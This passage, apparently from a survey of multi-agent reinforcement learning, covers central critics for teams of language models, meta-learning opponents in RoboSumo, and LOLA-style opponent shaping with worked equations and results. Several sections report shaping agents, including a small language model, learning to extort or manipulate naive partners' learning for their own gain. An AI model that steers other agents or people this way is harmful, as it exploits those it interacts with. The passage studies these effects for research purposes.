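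The work above concerns agents that have trained together, whereas McAlinden and colleagues study teams that must also work with teammates whose behaviour nobody controls. They prove that a critic can take those teammates' histories as input without biasing the learning signal, and work out when this makes the signal less noisy.

### Central critics for teams of language models

Researchers now use central critics to train language models to work in teams. An agent's observation is its prompt, its action is a whole response, and all the agents share a reward. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a critic that reads the full transcript and tool logs during training, while each agent works from a short extract. *AffectAgent* (2026) uses a form of MAPPO to train three agents that identify emotions together.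 One agent plans searches, one filters the evidence and one gives the answer.

The main alternative, GRPO, does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses, compares their rewards, and makes the better ones more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that GRPO is unstable when researchers apply it unchanged to several agents, but that scaling the learning signal separately for each agent restores stability.

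Amato describes a study in which Shuo Liu and colleagues, from Amato's own laboratory, directly compared a multi-agent version of GRPO, local critics and a central critic. The three performed about equally on short tasks with frequent rewards. The central critic was considerably better on long tasks with rare rewards, probably because a critic can estimate the value of an early message long before the final result is known.

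However, long transcripts are hard for a critic to use. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds a small network that keeps a running summary of each agent's situation. During training, the network learns to predict the partner's next action and facts the agent cannot observe. The central critic receives all the summaries, but each agent has only its own when it acts. On tasks including Minecraft building and web search, this worked better than a plain central critic, especially over many turns.

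As in the language experiment, the designers gave the agents a common goal, but this doesn't guarantee that every agent contributes. According to the survey, an early method of this kind doesn't directly address free-riding, in which an agent collects the team's reward while the others do the work.

### Wrestlers that learn how to adapt

MADDPG deals with changing agents by using more information in training. Al-Shedivat and colleagues instead trained agents to adapt quickly after meeting a new opponent. They built on model-agnostic meta-learning, a method that Abbeel had published earlier in 2017 with Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine. It looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a little experience is enough to produce a good policy. In its simplest form, the adaptation is a single step:

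$$\phi = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss in round $i$ (the negative of the total reward), $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\phi$ is the adapted policy. The original method chooses $\theta$ so that $\phi$ does well on the same task. Al-Shedivat and colleagues chose $\theta$ and $\alpha$ so that $\phi$ does well in round $i+1$, after the opponent has changed. The agent learns to turn experience against one version of an opponent into a policy for the next version. This can work only if one round contains some information about the next. In the experiments, the agents took three adaptation steps between rounds.

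The team first tried this on a six-legged robot that gradually lost the use of two legs over seven episodes. When the robot lost a pair of legs not used in training, the meta-learning agent started out worse than the others, caught up after one or two episodes and was clearly ahead by the sixth. Ordinary continued training, which the team calls tracking, did no better than not adapting.

In RoboSumo, a robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. There are three body types, and the team made the weaker ones heavier until all three won about equally often. In the main test, each round lasted three episodes, and after every round a more skilled version of the opponent, saved during earlier training, took its place. Each version had practised for 90 more episodes than the one before. Even so, the meta-learning agents in most cases raised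 their win rate within about 100 episodes, while the other agents' win rates often fell.

The advantage held only when experience was scarce. When the team varied the length of a round from 3 to 90 episodes, ordinary continued training caught up once rounds were longer than about 50 episodes. The meta-learning agents hardly benefited from the extra episodes, because they always took the same three steps from the same starting point.

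The team then ranked 105 agents, one for each combination of the three bodies, seven types of policy and adaptation, and five stages of training. The agents played 1,000 matches in random pairs, and both sides could adapt. Meta-learning agents had the highest skill ratings for every body and type of network. These matches used three-episode rounds, the condition that suits meta-learning best, so longer rounds might have produced a different order. Finally, the team made ten copies of each agent, for a population of 1,050, and ran ten generations of selection, removing losers and duplicating winners, after which meta-learners dominated the population.

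Al-Shedivat and colleagues also say their method makes training about ten times slower, looks only one round ahead, and probably won't work when rewards are rare.

RoboSumo tests adaptation in competition, so it is not evidence about cooperation. An agent that adapts quickly to an opponent might also quickly learn to exploit a trusting partner. In the main test, the opponent improved along a course fixed in advance, regardless of what the agent did. LOLA assumes instead that an agent's behaviour affects what the other agent learns.

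## Repeated games: LOLA and learned cooperation

A LOLA agent tries to do better against the opponent as it will be after the opponent's next learning step, whereas a naive learner considers only the current opponent. That step depends partly on how the LOLA agent plays, so the agent can gain by changing what the opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, where "opponent" means any other learner, including one worth cooperating with.

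Foerster and colleagues presented shaping as a route to cooperation, but the rule itself does not favour cooperation. A shaper steers the other learner towards whatever behaviour gives the shaper the most reward. The result can be a fair exchange or extortion, in which the other learner does most of the cooperating and the shaper takes most of the gain.

### The update rule

Let $V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be agent 1's expected return when the two agents' policies have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let $V^2$ be agent 2's. A naive learner follows the gradient of $V^1$ with $\theta_2$ held fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise

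$$V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that agent 2 would take if it were a naive learner, and the look-ahead rate $\eta$ is the assumed size of that step. If the step is small,

$$V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^T\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

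Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ gives the LOLA update, with $\delta$ as agent 1's own step size:

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\left[\nabla_{\theta_1} V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V^1)^T\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2\right]$$

The first term is the naive gradient. In the extra term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V^1$ measures how agent 1's return changes with agent 2's behaviour, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2$ measures how agent 2's own gradient changes with agent 1's behaviour. Their product gives the change in agent 1's behaviour that steers agent 2's learning towards a higher return for agent 1.

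(Strictly, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V^1$ also depends on $\theta_1$. Foerster and colleagues ignored this dependence in order to concentrate on the shaping effect.)

Predicting the opponent's step is not enough to produce cooperation. LookAhead, an older method, also predicts that step, but it treats the step as fixed and looks for a good reply. According to Zhao, Grosse and colleagues in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LookAhead ends in unconditional defection.

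### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not an experiment. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, let $p$ and $q$ be the chances that players 1 and 2 cooperate. With the payoffs given earlier, player 2's expected payoff is

$$V^2 = -2 - q + 2p$$

Player 2 loses 1 by cooperating, whatever $p$ is. Its gradient with respect to $q$ is therefore always −1, and player 1 cannot influence it. This makes LOLA's extra term zero, so a LOLA agent learns to defect just as a naive learner does.

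Now let them play repeatedly. Player 1 cooperates with chance $a$ if player 2 cooperated in the last round and with chance $b$ if it defected, while player 2 cooperates at a steady rate $q$. Player 1's overall rate of cooperation is then $b + (a-b)q$, and without discounting the average payoffs per round are

$$V^2 = -2 - q + 2\,(b + (a-b)q), \qquad V^1 = -2 - (b + (a-b)q) + 2q$$

Player 2's gradient is now $-1 + 2(a-b)$. Raising $a$ increases this gradient at a rate of 2, and raising $b$ lowers it at the same rate. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $q$ are all 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.25. One more unit of $q$ would be worth $2 - (a-b) = 2$ to player 1.

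| | For $a$ | For $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shaping term | 0.25 × 2 × 2 = +1 | 0.25 × 2 × (−2) = −1 |
| LOLA gradient | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The naive learner cooperates less whether the other player cooperated or defected. The LOLA agent moves towards tit-for-tat, cooperating more after cooperation and much less after defection. Once the gap between $a$ and $b$ exceeds 0.5, player 2's gradient is positive, and even a naive learner will start to cooperate.

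Player 1 can get player 2 to cooperate without playing full tit-for-tat. If player 1 stops at $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, player 2's payoff is $-2 + 0.2q$, so its best policy is still to cooperate every time. It then earns −1.8 while player 1 earns −0.6. With full tit-for-tat, both would earn −1. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such extortion strategies in 2012. LOLA can drift towards them. If player 2 already cooperates every time against tit-for-tat, the LOLA gradient for $a$ in this example is −0.5, so player 1 begins to withdraw its own cooperation. Player 2 cannot punish this because it cooperates at the same rate whatever player 1 did last, though another LOLA agent could.

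### What LOLA agents learned

In the experiments of Foerster and colleagues, a policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Because the policies are so small, the team could calculate the gradients exactly. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81.0% of cases and earned an average of −1.06 per round.

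Pairs of naive learners averaged a reward of −1.98 and, by the team's count, played tit-for-tat in 20.8% of cases. These two figures are hard to reconcile. A single cooperating pair out of 50 would produce that average and the reported standard deviation of 0.14, so the reward is probably the better guide to how often naive learners cooperated. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA's results fell to 66.4% tit-for-tat and an average reward of −1.17.

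The team also paired different kinds of learner:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

The naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, but LOLA gets the larger share. Foerster and colleagues call LOLA "a way to exploit a naive learner". An agent earns more by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two rules its opponent uses. A second-order agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, gains nothing from that assumption. The team left open whether an adversary that searches more widely, instead of following gradients, could exploit LOLA.

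The Coin Game is a harder test because agents have to cooperate through a series of moves. A red and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. If a share $m$ of the coins taken match the taker's colour, the two agents together gain $1 - 2(1-m) = 2m - 1$ points per coin. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately, so together they averaged 0 points per coin. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, which gives about 0.6 points per coin out of a possible 1.

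Those agents had access to each other's parameters, which is rarely realistic. When each had to infer the other's policy from its actions, the share fell to about 60%, or 0.2 points per coin. Most of the gain from cooperation therefore depended on information that a real opponent would probably keep private.

### Wrong assumptions about the opponent

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Second-order LOLA agents make a similar mistake, since each assumes that the other is a first-order LOLA agent. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) looks for a pair of updates that are consistent, meaning that each is the right LOLA step given the other. Calculating ever higher orders of LOLA doesn't always converge to such a pair, so *COLA* instead trains two neural networks to output the agents' updates, and penalises any mismatch between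 each update and the correct response to the other.

In the repeated dilemma, when the look-ahead rate was high (1.0), the consistent agents learned a noisy policy resembling tit-for-tat and earned close to the best possible total. At a low rate (0.03), agents expect to have little influence on each other and behave much like naive learners. Every method the team tried at that rate ended in defection.

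Consistency did not remove what the researchers call LOLA's arrogance, in which an agent acts as though it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself. In one of the team's test games, two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$, and their losses are $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$. Each wants its own number to be high and the total to be low. Naive learners who start from equal numbers settle at a total of 1, where each loses 0. A LOLA agent raises its number, expecting the other to back down. If both do this, the update above with $\eta = 0.1$ takes them to a total of 1.25, where each loses about 0.31. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can also miss the naive learners' stable outcomes, although many had blamed such failures on LOLA's inconsistency. They describe this as a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

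### The same policy in different parameters

LOLA's result depends on which parameterisation of a policy the programmer picks. A policy can have many, just as one can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Zhao and colleagues took the five-probability policies, on which LOLA reliably learns tit-for-tat, and mixed the parameters with an invertible transformation. The agents could still express all the same policies, but LOLA found tit-for-tat in none of 20 runs. It also often failed when a neural network produced the five probabilities.

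LOLA's gradient step limits how far the parameters move, but the same distance in parameters can mean a small or a large change in behaviour. This is a particular problem when an agent has to infer its opponent's policy, because actions reveal behaviour but not parameters. POLA instead penalises changes in behaviour directly. In its ideal form, two agents that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it. The practical versions only approximate this and usually need many simulated games per update.

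POLA agents with networks that remember the whole game almost always cooperated with each other, and they defected against an opponent that always defects. LOLA agents with the same networks often learned to defect. In the team's Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score, while LOLA agents soon learned to defect. The set-up differed from the 2017 one, so this result doesn't contradict the 80% figure. COLA and POLA fix separate problems, so COLA's updates still depend on the parameterisation and POLA's are still not consistent.

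### Disagreement about what is fair

The prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious cooperative outcome, but many real conflicts have several. For example, two firms may both gain from a common technical standard while each prefers its own. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that the usual methods for producing cooperation, including LOLA, can fail in such bargaining problems. Agents that train separately may settle on different ideas of a fair outcome. Each then treats the other's idea of cooperation as a kind of defection, so they fail to cooperate even though both would prefer to.

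The team addressed this by giving agents policies that can follow more than one norm, which raised cooperation considerably in its experiments but can't remove the problem entirely. An agent that accepts many divisions as fair is more likely to reach an agreement than one that insists on a single division, but it is also easier to exploit, because a partner can push it towards whichever division suits the partner best.

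### Language models as shapers

LOLA accounts for only one learning step ahead and needs second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for large models. In later methods, the shaper interacts with a learner through many of the learner's updates and is trained on its total reward across them. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. The shaper and its partner play five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner updates its parameters after every episode, and the shaper only after all five. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, so it can track how the partner is changing.

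In this version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Two naive learners ended at 1.00 each. When one player was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 over five seeds and its partner averaged 0.10. This is worse for the partner than the extortion in the worked example, where the victim gains slightly by cooperating, because the partner could have secured 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the partner cooperating, and then cut most of what remained.

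The same method helped both agents when their interests allowed it. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Agents in naive pairs averaged 1.30 each, while agents in pairs with a shaper averaged 3.96 each. In a modified dilemma, the shaper earned 5.88 and its partner 2.86, while naive learners earned 1.00 each. But the researchers had raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so the shaper, though still as selfish as before, no longer had any reason to exploit a cooperating partner.

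Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. This shifted the equilibrium to the shaper cooperating and the partner defecting, because an agent rewarded for the total will cooperate even with a defector. The experiments used one small model that answers with single letters, so they don't show what happens when agents can negotiate or make threats in words.

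### Cooperation from varied partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn to cooperate without any special mechanism for shaping. The agents were small recurrent networks that remembered all the earlier rounds of a game. Each played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against random fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of partner it had. On average over ten seeds, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, both under ordinary reinforcement learning and under a new method that plans with a learned model of the game.

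When the team removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended in mutual defection. They also defected if they knew from the start who their partner was. So the variety of partners seems to matter because it forces agents to use a partner's moves to work out how to respond.

The researchers ran further experiments with the planning method to trace how this leads to cooperation. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner and adapt within a single game. The researchers then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated. On this account, extortion is a step towards cooperation if each agent can both extort and be swayed.

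The last stage was less reliable with ordinary reinforcement learning, where some pairs later fell back into defection. The games had a fixed length, so perfectly rational players would defect throughout. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, an assumption that may not hold for more capable agents. They suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since these models already adapt to what is in their prompts, but did not test any.

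### A tournament of shaping methods

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, a system that discovers a learning rule automatically. A small network takes an agent's record of its last match as input and outputs a change to the agent's policy. The team trained this network to maximise the agent's return over a lifetime of matches against copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies, and later against opponents trained to exploit it. After training, the rule needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs.

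The team then ran a round-robin tournament for each game, leaving out matches between copies of the same method. In the matrix games, each pairing played 50 matches of 20 rounds, many times over. LOLA took part in the form that infers the opponent's policy from its actions:

| Game | LOLA's place | LOLA's score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2nd of 9 | 1.96 | 2.18 |
| Matching pennies | 6th of 7 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
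| Chicken | 4th of 7 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Stag Hunt | 4th of 7 | 3.55 | 3.67 |

DUOS won the prisoner's dilemma and came first overall among the four methods that played all five games. LOLA came second in the dilemma, which is respectable for a rule from 2017, but has no overall rank because it did not play the Coin Game. Lee and colleagues also reproduced LOLA's original result with exact gradients (−1.04, against −1.98 for naive learners).

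LOLA also exploited naive learners much less than DUOS did. In this dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, LOLA scored 2.90 against a naive learner, which scored 2.60. DUOS scored 3.96 and the naive learner 0.90. By the last match, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When the team replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore induced the cooperation by changing its policy over the course of the matches, not by holding to a fixed threat. Yet two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds by the end, so the same learning rule produced extortion or cooperation depending on the partner.

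In the game of Chicken, shapers that have learned only to exploit can do badly against each other. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if neither does, they get 0. Two of the other shaping methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, had trained only against naive learners, which give way. They averaged about 3.9 per round against those learners, but 0.06 and 0.26 against each other, because neither gave way. The naive learner finished second in the Chicken tournament, ahead of LOLA, DUOS, M-FOS and SHAPER.
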